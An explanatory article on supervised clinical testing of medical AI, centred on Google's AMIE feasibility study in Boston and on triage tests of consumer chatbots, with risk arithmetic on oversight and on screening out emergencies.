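# Testing medical AI under clinician supervision, and how a suggestion differs from an autonomous decision

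## What separates a suggestion from a decision

In supervised testing, real patients use a medical AI system for the first time while clinicians watch it or check its output. Developers usually do this after testing the system on exam questions and on actors playing patients, and before letting it act alone. Newer systems use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can discuss a person's symptoms. These systems can question a patient before a visit, propose diagnoses or advise on where to seek care. Utah has a programme that lets AI models refill prescriptions, as Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues note in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026).

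Suppose a woman with a cough has a clinic visit booked for Thursday, and on Tuesday she answers an AI's questions by text chat. In one arrangement, the AI lists the conditions that could explain the cough, and her doctor gets the list before the visit. In another, the AI concludes that the cough is the tail end of a cold, tells her she doesn't need to come, and cancels the visit. The cough is actually caused by a blood clot in the lung, which the same AI overlooks in both cases. In the first arrangement, she still sees a doctor on Thursday, who may notice that she is short of breath and that one calf is swollen. In the second, she stays home, so the doctor doesn't get that chance.

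The two uses differ in what happens to the patient if no human acts on the output. A candidate suggestion is an AI output that changes a patient's care only if a person adopts it. The list is a candidate suggestion because the visit goes ahead as booked if nobody reads it. The cancellation is an autonomous decision, an output that takes effect unless a person steps in.

A visit can go ahead even if the clinician hasn't read the AI's suggestions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, at a Boston clinic on patients who were about to see a primary care clinician. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's notes beforehand, but the visits still took place.

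American billing rules draw nearly the same line. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US clinicians use for billing, and its *CPT Appendix S*, as revised by its editorial panel in May 2026, sorts autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must implement or reject it. At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to cancel an impending action, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a clinician intervenes. The older wording, in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, required a clinician's "action to implement" at Level I and "initiative to contest" at Level III. Level I outputs are therefore candidate suggestions, although the AMA classifies the software as "autonomous". A vendor's use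 of that word doesn't show what happens by default if a clinician does nothing.

The human who adopts a suggestion has to be a clinician or a colleague with the job of checking it, so unreviewed advice that tells a patient to stay away from care counts as a decision. If the AI tells the woman that her cough can wait, she is the one who cancels, and one could argue that she has adopted the suggestion, but the evidence that patients can do this checking is poor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and let most of them consult a chatbot. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. The conditions that people gave as their own answers were correct 38.7% of the time, so they had filtered out very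 little. Poursoltan and colleagues likewise count only health system staff as the "human" who oversees an AI.

### Who checks, and when

Under live supervision, as in the Boston study, a clinician watches the AI's conversation as it happens and can interrupt it. Under review before release, a clinician must approve the output before it reaches the patient or takes effect. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) describes a version of AMIE designed for this kind of review. The AI takes the patient's history, a second component blocks any individual medical advice, and a physician edits the draft note and message before deciding whether to send anything. Under retrospective review, a clinician checks all or a sample of the outputs after they have taken effect.

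Review before release keeps every output a suggestion, because nothing reaches the patient if the reviewer never opens the file. Under retrospective review, the outputs are decisions, because the action has already happened when the clinician looks. Under live supervision, the AI decides what the patient reads, because each sentence appears on the screen unless the supervisor interrupts. In Boston, it did not decide what care the patient received, which still depended on the clinician at the visit. One system can make both suggestions and decisions in the same conversation, so a study protocol has to apply the test to each output.

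The usual vocabulary can mislead because "asynchronous" describes oversight of both suggestions and decisions. Poursoltan and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" for a person who reviews an output and chooses whether to use it, and "human-on-the-loop" for an AI that acts first while staff provide "asynchronous" oversight. Stutz and Harris also call their review asynchronous, but their physician works after the conversation and before release. Poursoltan and colleagues also describe silent deployment, in which the AI makes no suggestion because it runs on real cases without any decision-maker seeing its output.

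*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) says that, in general, developers should specify human involvement deliberately and not assume it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* ties the timing of that involvement to the risk, so an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while diagnosis and treatment need control points beforehand.

### What an early study can ask

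A feasibility study is a small early study of whether clinicians can deliver and test an intervention safely in practice, not whether it improves health. *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition, which is a study of whether something can be done, whether to proceed with it and, if so, how. A pilot study addresses the same questions by running a future study, or part of one, on a smaller scale. According to *Evaluating the Feasibility of Technology-Based Interventions in Disability and Rehabilitation*, such work focuses less on outcomes than on process, such as whether the team can recruit patients, collect the data and deliver the intervention.

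Some studies also carry the label without deserving it. Bond, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in *Pilot and feasibility studies*, found that many publications used it because they were small or lacked a sample size calculation, not because they prepared for a larger trial. Anyone judging an AI feasibility study can ask which later trial it is meant to inform.

The outputs under test are mostly differential diagnoses, management plans and triage. A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. A management plan sets out the proposed tests, treatment and follow-up. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it, so telling the woman not to come is an act of triage. Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than she is. It can delay the treatment of serious illness, while the opposite error,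 overtriage, uses scarce resources on people who did not need them, as *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* explains.

Published undertriage rates for AI vary widely. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports a range from 2% to 17.2%, and found no study with a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a much higher rate on written cases. OpenAI's consumer health tool undertriaged 52% of those that clinicians had classed as emergencies. For some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes), it recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, with no clinician to review the advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how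 much of such a result is due to the model, and compares structured test questions with messages phrased as a patient might write them. Its experiments covered other models, not ChatGPT Health, so the 52% is still a warning, though a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

### Why good results with actors are not enough

Developers often run simulated consultations, in which trained actors play patients from written cases, before they test medical AI with real patients. AMIE had matched primary care physicians in such simulations, and outperformed them on some measures, but it still needed testing with real patients, which took place in Boston.

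Whoever writes a case has already done some of the doctor's work by deciding which symptoms matter and putting them into words. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such a case and a patient's raw complaint the preformulation gap.

Bean and colleagues gave three language models the full text of ten medical scenarios, and the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When members of the public described the same scenarios to the same models, they named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group who used web search or whatever else they liked. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out needed information. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers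 then replaced the people with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better, at 60.7%, but their scores on individual scenarios had no relationship to real people's scores.

These results are only indirect evidence about actors. The participants were reading from a script and were not ill, and the models date from 2024 and were not designed to take a medical history. A system that questions people methodically, as AMIE does, may recover much of what they leave out, but a developer can only learn this by testing it with patients.

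Real patients also differ from actors in what they have at stake. Brodeur and colleagues list anxiety, uneven health literacy and unpredictable symptoms among the things scripts capture badly, and their patients rated AMIE lower for trust than actors had in earlier studies. The mix of cases can differ too. Stutz and Harris say their 60 constructed scenarios do not represent clinical practice, so a clinic that sees mostly coughs and sore backs could have an error rate well above or below the one measured on those scenarios.

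### A simple model of the risk

For an AI error to hurt someone, the AI has to make it, everyone has to miss it or let it stand, and it has to matter to the patient's health. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of harm per case:

R = e × m × a

Here e is the share of cases in which the AI makes a potentially harmful error, m is the share of those errors that nobody corrects, and a is the share of uncorrected errors that cause harm.

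In a hypothetical example, e is 5%, m is 20% and a is 10%. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 potentially harmful errors. Clinicians correct 40 of them, and one of the 10 they miss harms a patient. Without the clinicians' check, m = 1, so all 50 errors get through and five patients are harmed. To return to one harm per 1,000 cases without the check, the developer would have to cut e from 5% to 1%.

The value of m is the hardest to guess from a protocol. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that a nominal human in the loop is insufficient when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time or face too many outputs. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the biases that oversight has to counter. A reviewer who approves everything leaves m at 1, even if the workflow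 includes a review step. Review can also miss errors of omission. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), the failures that remained after training were mainly undertriage and missed warning signs, and they included questions that the AI never asked. A filter on the AI's text cannot catch an unasked question, and a doctor who reads only the transcript will probably struggle to notice it too, though a doctor who examines the patient may not.

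The model omits a lot, including the dependence between its factors. The errors that clinicians miss may well be the dangerous ones. The table keeps the earlier averages (50 errors, 20% of them uncorrected, 10% of all errors harmful if uncorrected) but splits the errors into two hypothetical groups.

| Kind of error | Errors per 1,000 cases | Uncorrected | Share that harms if uncorrected | Harms |
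|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot, mostly minor | 40 | 2 | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| Hard to spot, often serious | 10 | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |
| All | 50 | 10 | 10% | 3.25 |

Harm is now more than three times what the averages predicted. The formula still holds if one measures a only among the errors that got through, where it is 32.5%. Using a panel's average rating of all the AI's errors instead will underestimate the risk. The 2% undertriage rate in the review of primary care tools came from a study with a stricter definition limited to harm, so it may already account for part of a. If so, multiplying by a again would discount it twice and also underestimate the risk.

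R also counts only the harm caused by the AI's errors. Clinicians err without AI, and an AI may prevent some of those errors. Stutz and Harris found that AMIE's notes contained invented details about as often as clinicians' notes contained misremembered ones. In a study of hospital quality measures that Poursoltan and colleagues cite, the AI was right and the human reviewer wrong in nearly half of their disagreements. R also omits the harm done when a clinician overrules a correct output. It therefore cannot show whether patients end up better off, which requires a comparison with ordinary care.

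The model is most useful for interpreting a study's design. Patient selection lowers e and a. If staff have already sent emergencies elsewhere, the AI sees fewer cases in which it can make a dangerous mistake, and a mistake has less time to do damage if the patient will see a doctor soon. The form of the output can lower e and m. An AI that lists diagnoses without recommending treatment has fewer ways to be wrong, and the doctor has to choose from the list rather than simply approve a single confident answer. Supervision by someone who can halt a session lowers m. If a team later removes the supervisor and admits the excluded patients in the same step, it raises all three factors at once and will have trouble telling which of them caused any harm that follows.

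## A supervised study from start to finish

Brodeur and colleagues ran the AMIE study with Google between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study, which had no comparison group.

The team released its results in March 2026, before peer review. Schaekermann (2026) announced the peer-reviewed version on 8 October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The figures news outlets reported from that version match the March ones, except for how often the supervising physicians had to correct AMIE or add to what it wrote.

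### Recruiting the patients

Triage and the study's entry rules kept out many of the people for whom a mistake would have been most dangerous. The clinic uses "urgent care" for appointments about a new problem, such as a rash or a sore back, not for emergencies. Its triage had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*, a news summary of the Lancet version. The trial registration, reproduced in MedPath's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, limits the study to adults whose medical record lists English as a primary language. It excludes visits about pregnancy or a psychiatric concern, visits to register with a new doctor, and follow-up visits. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer because the physician watched through screen-sharing.

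Staff invited patients to take part during booking. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that patients had ample time to read the protocol and that staff assured them refusing would not affect their care. Interested patients consented by phone and then received an online consent form.

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients said yes on the phone.

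| Stage | Patients | Lost before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Consented by phone | 140 | 20 did not complete the online form, 6 did not show up for the chat |
| Started the chat | 114 | 7 had technical problems or deviated from the protocol, 5 had system failures, 2 met an exclusion criterion |
| Completed the chat | 100 | 2 did not attend their visit |
| Included in the analysis | 98 | |

The researchers put enrolment at about 10% of urgent care visits. That matches the 140 people who agreed by phone, but the 98 in the analysis were less than 7% of visits.

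The two late exclusions happened because the patients wanted to talk about something other than the reason for the visit in their records. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a mental health concern. Screening patients by their booking reason is likely to let a few such cases reach the AI.

The two missed visits would be a concern if AMIE had reassured the patients enough to stay at home. One patient had booked a video visit but was outside Massachusetts that day, so state law did not allow the appointment. The other's symptoms had cleared up. The team later checked both records and found that both patients had since followed up with their primary care clinician and had come to no harm from missing the appointment.

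Participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, while people over 60 accounted for more than half of all urgent care visits in those months. Their complaints also differed somewhat. Back and neck pain made up 12% of diagnoses in the study, compared with 5% in the clinic as a whole. The study had no metabolic or hormonal cases, which made up 6% of the clinic's visits. About a quarter of participants had already asked a chatbot about their health.

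### A pause after ten patients, and a new model after fifty

The team began with a pilot of ten patients seen by five attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training). Recruitment then paused, as the protocol required, while hospital staff read all the data, including every transcript, to check that the supervision was working. They found no reason to change the protocol, and the study continued.

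A pause like this takes little effort and can reveal frequent problems, such as a supervisor who cannot see the patient's screen properly. It is much less likely to reveal rarer ones. A fault that occurs in one chat in ten would be absent from a batch of ten about a third of the time.

AMIE runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models. It started the study on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the research infrastructure was short of computing power and its replies became slow. Halfway through the study, after 50 encounters, the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers expected only a minimal loss in performance.

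The later patients therefore talked to a different model from the one whose transcripts staff had read during the pause. The main results combine both models. Reporting them separately would not help much, because with about 49 patients per model, the difference between models in how often the top three diagnoses included the correct one would be uncertain by roughly 17 percentage points either way. A developer who has to change models during a study could at least repeat the pause.

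### The chat and the physician watching it

Up to five days before the visit, the patient joined a secure video call, shared their screen and opened AMIE through a web link. One of seven supervising physicians stayed on the call throughout, with camera and microphone off. AMIE received only what the patient typed. It had no access to the patient's medical record or voice, and could not examine them.

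AMIE's software tracks a conversation's progress and moves it from one phase to the next. AMIE asked about the complaint, followed up on the symptoms, and covered past illnesses, medication and family history. It ended by presenting possible diagnoses and next steps as topics to discuss at the visit. The team had instructed it to leave the treatment plan and any treatment decisions to the clinician.

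The supervisor had to stop the session if any of four criteria was met:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- the patient showed significant emotional distress related to the chat
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation
- the patient explicitly asked to end the session

The third criterion relies on the supervisor's judgement, and the researchers say they deliberately left the criteria flexible so that many situations could qualify. The fourth covers more than safety, because a patient who got bored and asked to leave would have counted.

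The registered plan called for the supervisor to debrief the patient after the chat and correct any errors, invented details or other problems in what AMIE had written. A supervisor who noticed a minor mistake could therefore let the chat continue and correct the mistake before the call ended, and it would not count as a safety stop.

### Who saw what

The patient and the supervisor saw the list of possible diagnoses on the screen. The treating clinician received it in a transcript of the chat, along with a summary. AMIE also produced a management plan for each patient, but the team stored it for research and didn't show it to the patient or the treating clinician. The clinicians also didn't get the reasoning that AMIE generated between its messages, mainly because it was too long to read before a visit.

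The diagnoses were therefore candidate suggestions that reached real patients. The management plans could not affect anyone's care, so the study tested them in a silent deployment. The distinction is slightly unclear because the researchers also describe AMIE as ending its chats with "next steps", and a next step for the clinician to consider is at least the beginning of a plan.

The trial registration, however, lists the quality of AMIE's "diagnostic and management plans" among the things to investigate and adds that "these will not be shared with the patient or physician". The plans were to be generated afterwards and compared with the actual diagnosis and management plan. A copy on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, has the same wording and a 2026 copyright date, so it seems that nobody corrected the entry after the last patients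 had taken part.

The registration compares the "diagnostic plans" with the patient's actual diagnosis, which suggests that the diagnoses themselves were meant to stay hidden. The published account is clear that patients saw them. A "diagnostic plan" can also mean the tests a doctor intends to order, and the team did keep those private. Most likely the design changed after registration, though the entry could also have been badly worded from the start.

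The difference matters because a chatbot that only takes a history can't frighten a patient by naming a disease. Someone judging the study would want to see the protocol version that the hospital's ethics board approved.

The registration also differs from the published study in smaller ways. The registered plan was to review charts four weeks after the visit, but the team did so after eight, which probably made the final diagnoses more reliable. Recruitment was to continue until new patients stopped adding new kinds of diagnosis, with a target of 100 to 200 patients, whereas the researchers say they had specified in advance that they would stop at 100. The registration also lists recruitment as the primary endpoint in one place and chat terminations as the first of the primary outcomes in another.

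### The visit and the chart review

AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff emailed the transcript to the treating clinician. This took time, which helps explain why some clinicians had not read it before the visit. The visit went ahead as booked, in person or by video. Of the 100 patients who finished the chat, 62 had appointments with attending physicians, 26 with residents (qualified doctors still in specialist training) and 12 with nurse practitioners.

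Eight weeks later, three internists from the study team read each patient's record, including later test results, scans and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. Two of the three then compared AMIE's list with that diagnosis, first separately and then together where they disagreed. On their five-point scale, 5 meant the list contained the actual diagnosis and 4 meant it contained something very close, and both counted as correct.

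In 35 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis was just the treating clinician's opinion, with no test or specialist involved, often because the problem went away by itself. The clinician may have read AMIE's list before forming that opinion, so AMIE could have influenced the diagnosis that the panel later used to grade AMIE. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher where no test had confirmed the diagnosis. This influence could explain that, but simple complaints are also easier to diagnose, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 46 cases with a confirming test are the better guide, and the researchers report that accuracy remained high in those.

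### Stops and remarks

The supervisors made no safety stops in 100 chats. According to the March report, they made remarks to patients on three occasions, during the chat or at the end of it:

- One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have.
- One explained under what circumstances the patient should seek emergency care.
- One corrected AMIE after it stated that the date of a patient's surgery was in the future, when the surgery had already taken place.

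AMIE reportedly said something false in only one of the three cases, the one with the mistaken date. In the other two, the supervisor apparently felt that something was missing. Physicians watching live therefore filled at least two gaps of a kind that is often hard to notice in a transcript. Both gaps concerned emergencies, even though the clinic had already excluded patients known to need emergency care.

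The count is higher in the Lancet version. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination (a detail the AI made up) and clinical clarification in five cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* describes the five as chats in which supervisors added missing clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six" chats, presumably because the hallucination may have occurred in one of the five.

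The hallucination could well be the surgery date, which would leave three clarifications that the March report did not mention. Perhaps the team later reviewed the debriefs and counted more of the supervisors' comments. The number of corrections depends on what counts as one, so a protocol should define a correction as carefully as it defines a stop. Under either count, the patients didn't get AMIE's output alone, though what zero stops can prove about safety is a separate question.

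### How good the diagnoses and plans were

AMIE's first candidate was correct in 55 of 98 cases (56%). The correct diagnosis was among the first three candidates in 73 cases (74%) and among the first seven in 88 (90%), and longer lists did not raise that number. Eight of the 88 were near misses, so the exact diagnosis was on the list in 80 cases (82%). The 90% figure describes a list of up to seven conditions that a clinician still had to sort through, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the rate at which AMIE gets the diagnosis right.

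The team also compared AMIE's lists and management plans with those of the treating clinicians. Three internists from a group of eight rated each case, and the researchers used the middle rating. Some of the eight had also supervised chats, but none rated a case they had supervised.

The evaluators were not supposed to know which output came from the AI, so the team first made the two outputs look alike. It cut the longer list of diagnoses, usually AMIE's, to the length of the shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote every management plan into the same template, with two steps each for diagnosis, treatment and follow-up.

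The blinding worked only partly. The evaluators made a guess about the source in 84% of cases and were correct in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers nevertheless present the 59% as a sign that the blinding held up.

When the evaluators compared the two lists of diagnoses side by side, they rated them equal in 67 cases, preferred the clinician's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. For management plans, they preferred the clinician's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25. They also rated each output separately on a five-point scale, and the table shows how many of the 98 got the top rating. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, adjusted for the team's five comparisons.

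| What the evaluators rated | AMIE | Clinicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 59 | 66 | 0.6 |
| Plan: appropriateness | 64 | 74 | 0.1 |
| Plan: safety | 86 | 87 | 1.0 |
| Plan: practicality | 73 | 91 | 0.003 |
| Plan: cost effectiveness | 66 | 86 | 0.004 |

The clinicians clearly did better on practicality and cost. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say this was expected, because the clinicians could examine the patient, read the record and draw on their experience of working in that clinic. Their explanation is plausible, and AMIE might improve with access to the record, but the study did not test this.

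The researchers found no significant difference on the other three measures, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam describe AMIE and the clinicians as "on par" in overall quality. But with 98 patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size, and the clinicians got more top ratings on every line of the table. Two of AMIE's plans received the second-lowest rating for safety, while none of the clinicians' plans scored below the midpoint. Those two plans caused no harm because the people treating the patients never saw them.

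The clinicians had AMIE's transcript and summary available, and many had read them. The ratings therefore compare AMIE, working alone from a text chat, with clinicians who saw the patient in person and often had AMIE's list too. They can't show how the same clinicians would have done without AMIE.

### What patients and clinicians thought

The evaluators rated the conversations highly. They gave AMIE the top rating for drawing out the main complaint in 97 of 98 cases. Their few unfavourable ratings were for gaps in the history, including inadequate family history in four cases and inadequate past medical history in two.

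Patients rated AMIE lower than the physicians did on all four questions that both groups answered, including how empathetic it was, though most of their ratings were still favourable. They liked its politeness and felt that it listened. Fewer than half agreed that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy, but most of the rest were neutral.

Patients also filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes to AI in general before the chat, after the chat, and after the visit. It included statements such as "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous". Their answers became more positive after the chat (p < 0.001) and remained so after the visit. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of this change came from AMIE itself. The patients had volunteered for an AI study and knew that a doctor was watching, and both could have made them rate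 AI more favorably.

The treating clinicians returned 60 surveys, 44 of them from visits for which they had been able to read AMIE's notes. In 33 of those 44 cases, they found the notes helpful for preparing, and in four they found them somewhat unhelpful. In 25, they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did in the visit. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers could not determine whether such changes made care better or worse.

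Digital Trends writes that doctors reviewed the transcript before 44 of 98 visits, but 38 of those visits had no survey, so the true number could be anywhere from 44 to 82. If the clinicians who liked AMIE were more likely to return the survey, the 75% figure for those who found it helpful is too high.

In interviews, ten clinicians who had seen many of the patients compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student. They said patients arrived better organised, so clinicians could spend the visit checking the story and discussing what to do. Some complained that the transcript arrived outside their usual preparation time and made them review the same patient twice.

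One clinician rated the preparation with AMIE as somewhat harmful. Libnanews links this rating to a case in which AMIE listed lymphoma, a cancer of the blood, among the possible diagnoses, and the clinician feared this had made the patient anxious. TechTarget reports the same case. No supervisor had stopped that chat, although emotional distress was one of the four criteria for doing so. A patient's worry may not show in typed messages, or may only grow in the days before the visit.

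### Google's part in the study

Google's parent company, Alphabet, provided funding, and Google employees who may own Alphabet stock were among the authors. The hospital sent the transcripts to Google for analysis after removing identifying details. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at an institute within the hospital, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. His initials match those of one of the two physicians who scored AMIE's diagnoses.

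This doesn't mean the results are wrong, and the team published unflattering details such as the clinicians' better ratings on cost and practicality. But the scoring involved judgement, especially about which near misses to count as correct, and people with a stake in the result did some of the scoring. Outsiders can't simply rerun the study to check, because the team has not released AMIE's code or the instructions it gave the model, citing the risks of unsupervised use among its reasons.

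## Choosing patients and leaving out emergencies

Before any patient in Boston chatted with AMIE, clinic staff had decided that the patient didn't need emergency care. Screening patients this way makes a study safer, because the AI handles fewer dangerous cases and its mistakes do less damage. But deciding who can wait is the hardest part of triage, and a study with this design can't show whether the AI could do it.

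Brodeur and colleagues describe AMIE's ability to send real patients from the chat to an emergency department as unstudied, because no patient in their study needed to go. They add that its training covers recommending an emergency visit. Without any such cases in the study, an AI that never recommended emergency care would have done just as well on this point.

### What screening does to the numbers

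Suppose that 1,000 people call a clinic and 20 of them have an emergency. Staff recognise 19 of these and send them to hospital. An AI that misses half of all emergencies then assesses the remaining 981 callers, one of whom has an emergency that the staff missed. On average, the AI misses 0.5 emergencies per 1,000 original callers. If the same AI assesses all 1,000 callers without the staff, it still misses half of the emergencies, but that is now 10 on average, which is 20 times as many.

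The table repeats the calculation for better AIs.

| Share of emergencies the AI misses | Missed per 1,000 callers, after staff screening | Missed per 1,000 callers, AI sorting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 10 |

The staff miss one emergency per 1,000 callers. To match them, an AI working alone would have to miss no more than 5% of emergencies. After screening, even the worst AI in the table misses fewer than one emergency per 1,000 callers.

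A small study of screened patients is unlikely to reveal a difference between these AIs. If a team enrols 100 of the 981 callers, the chance of including an emergency is about 10%. An AI that misses half of all emergencies would therefore miss one in about 5% of such studies, and the other 95% would record no missed emergency. To encounter 20 emergencies, the team would need nearly 20,000 screened patients or 1,000 unscreened callers.

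The example assumes, probably too generously, that the AI is as good at finding the one remaining emergency as it would have been at finding the other 19. The staff may have missed that case because the caller described it vaguely, and the AI may get the same description. If the AI misses every emergency that the staff miss, the figure after screening is 1 per 1,000, not 0.5. But the AI might ask a question that a busy receptionist left out.

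### How emergencies get past the screening

Staff can only screen the problem that the patient tells them about. In Boston, two of the 114 people who started a chat wanted to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for. A patient may not want to explain an embarrassing or frightening symptom on the phone, and may first mention it in the text chat with the AI. That symptom could signal an emergency, even though the study's design assumes there are none.

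Symptoms can also get worse after the screening. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit, long enough for a mild infection to become serious. In the invented example, if two of the 981 screened callers become emergencies before they see a doctor, the number of emergencies in the group rises from one to three. The chance that a study of 100 of these patients includes at least one emergency then rises from about 10% to about 28%.

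A team can repeat the screening with little effort. It can start the chat with a short, fixed list of emergency questions, tell every patient which changes mean they should go to hospital, and ask the questions again on the day of the visit. One AMIE supervisor had to explain to a patient when to seek emergency care, which a standard message at the end of every chat would have covered. The team can also count how many enrolled patients went to an emergency department between booking and visit, to get a rough idea of how many emergencies the screening misses.

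### Who else is left out

The Boston study's other entry rules also excluded people whose cases might have been harder. Brodeur and colleagues left out pregnant patients because of constraints from the hospital's ethics board, and patients with mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for those complaints in simulations. Patients also needed a single main complaint and an account on the clinic's online portal. The researchers think that requiring a computer made the group younger and hid some technical difficulties that a wider group would have had.

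The loss of older patients may matter most. The supervising physicians said these patients often needed long chats because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. An AI has more to overlook in such patients, so a low error rate in a younger group may not hold for them.

There is still a good case for starting with a narrow group of patients. The first patients take a risk that nobody can estimate well, so it makes sense to begin with those who have the least to lose from an error. A narrow group also leaves the team fewer possible explanations to sort through if something goes wrong. The restricted drug list in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals follows similar logic.

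Evidence from another system supports the mental health exclusion. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports how often ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in written cases where patients described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases. For one patient who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 runs when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results. A developer who saw these results in written cases would have no reason to try the system on patients yet.

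Narrow entry rules become a problem when people forget that they limit who the result applies to. A result from English-speaking adults who had one complaint and access to a computer doesn't support offering the tool to everyone who calls. The team can guard against this by recording how many people each rule excluded, listing the rules whenever it reports the result, and then relaxing one rule at a time.

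### AI that advises the public

No staff screen people before they use a consumer health chatbot, so people with emergencies will use one, whatever the developer intended. Most of the evidence on how well chatbots triage these people comes from written cases.

The 52% undertriage rate for ChatGPT Health comes from a test that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York ran on 9–11 January 2026, days after the launch. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory values. They ran each of these 60 cases in 16 variants that changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance. Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. The prompt required the tool to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor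 at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask questions first.

Of the 960 responses, 64 were about clear emergencies, and the tool undertriaged 33 of those (52%), rating them as less urgent than they were. All 64 came from two scenarios. According to the test's supplementary tables, the tool undertriaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it did not undertriage in any of 128 responses. The rate across all six scenarios is 17%. How often the tool would miss a real emergency depends on which emergencies people bring to it, so that rate can't be estimated from either percentage.

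The asthma answers show a more specific weakness. The tool identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. He was not yet in respiratory failure, but he had used his inhaler four times with only partial relief. The researchers suggest that the tool identifies classic emergencies but fails when the danger is that an illness will get worse. This is plausible, but two scenarios are weak evidence for it.

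In borderline cases, the tool's triage level shifted in 13% of responses when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. The tool also overtriaged 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, mostly by recommending a routine appointment, but it sent none of them to an emergency department.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reports a retest of the same 60 cases on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The team varied how it asked the question and how the model had to answer. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases, where any answer less urgent than "emergency department now" counted as undertriage.

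| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One letter only | 21% |

The free-text answers that counted as failures typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory values, the models named the condition, told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, and said to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Two language models then converted each answer into a letter, and mostly scored this advice as C (see a doctor within 24–48 hours). Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A real user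 could reply, but the test ended after the first answer.

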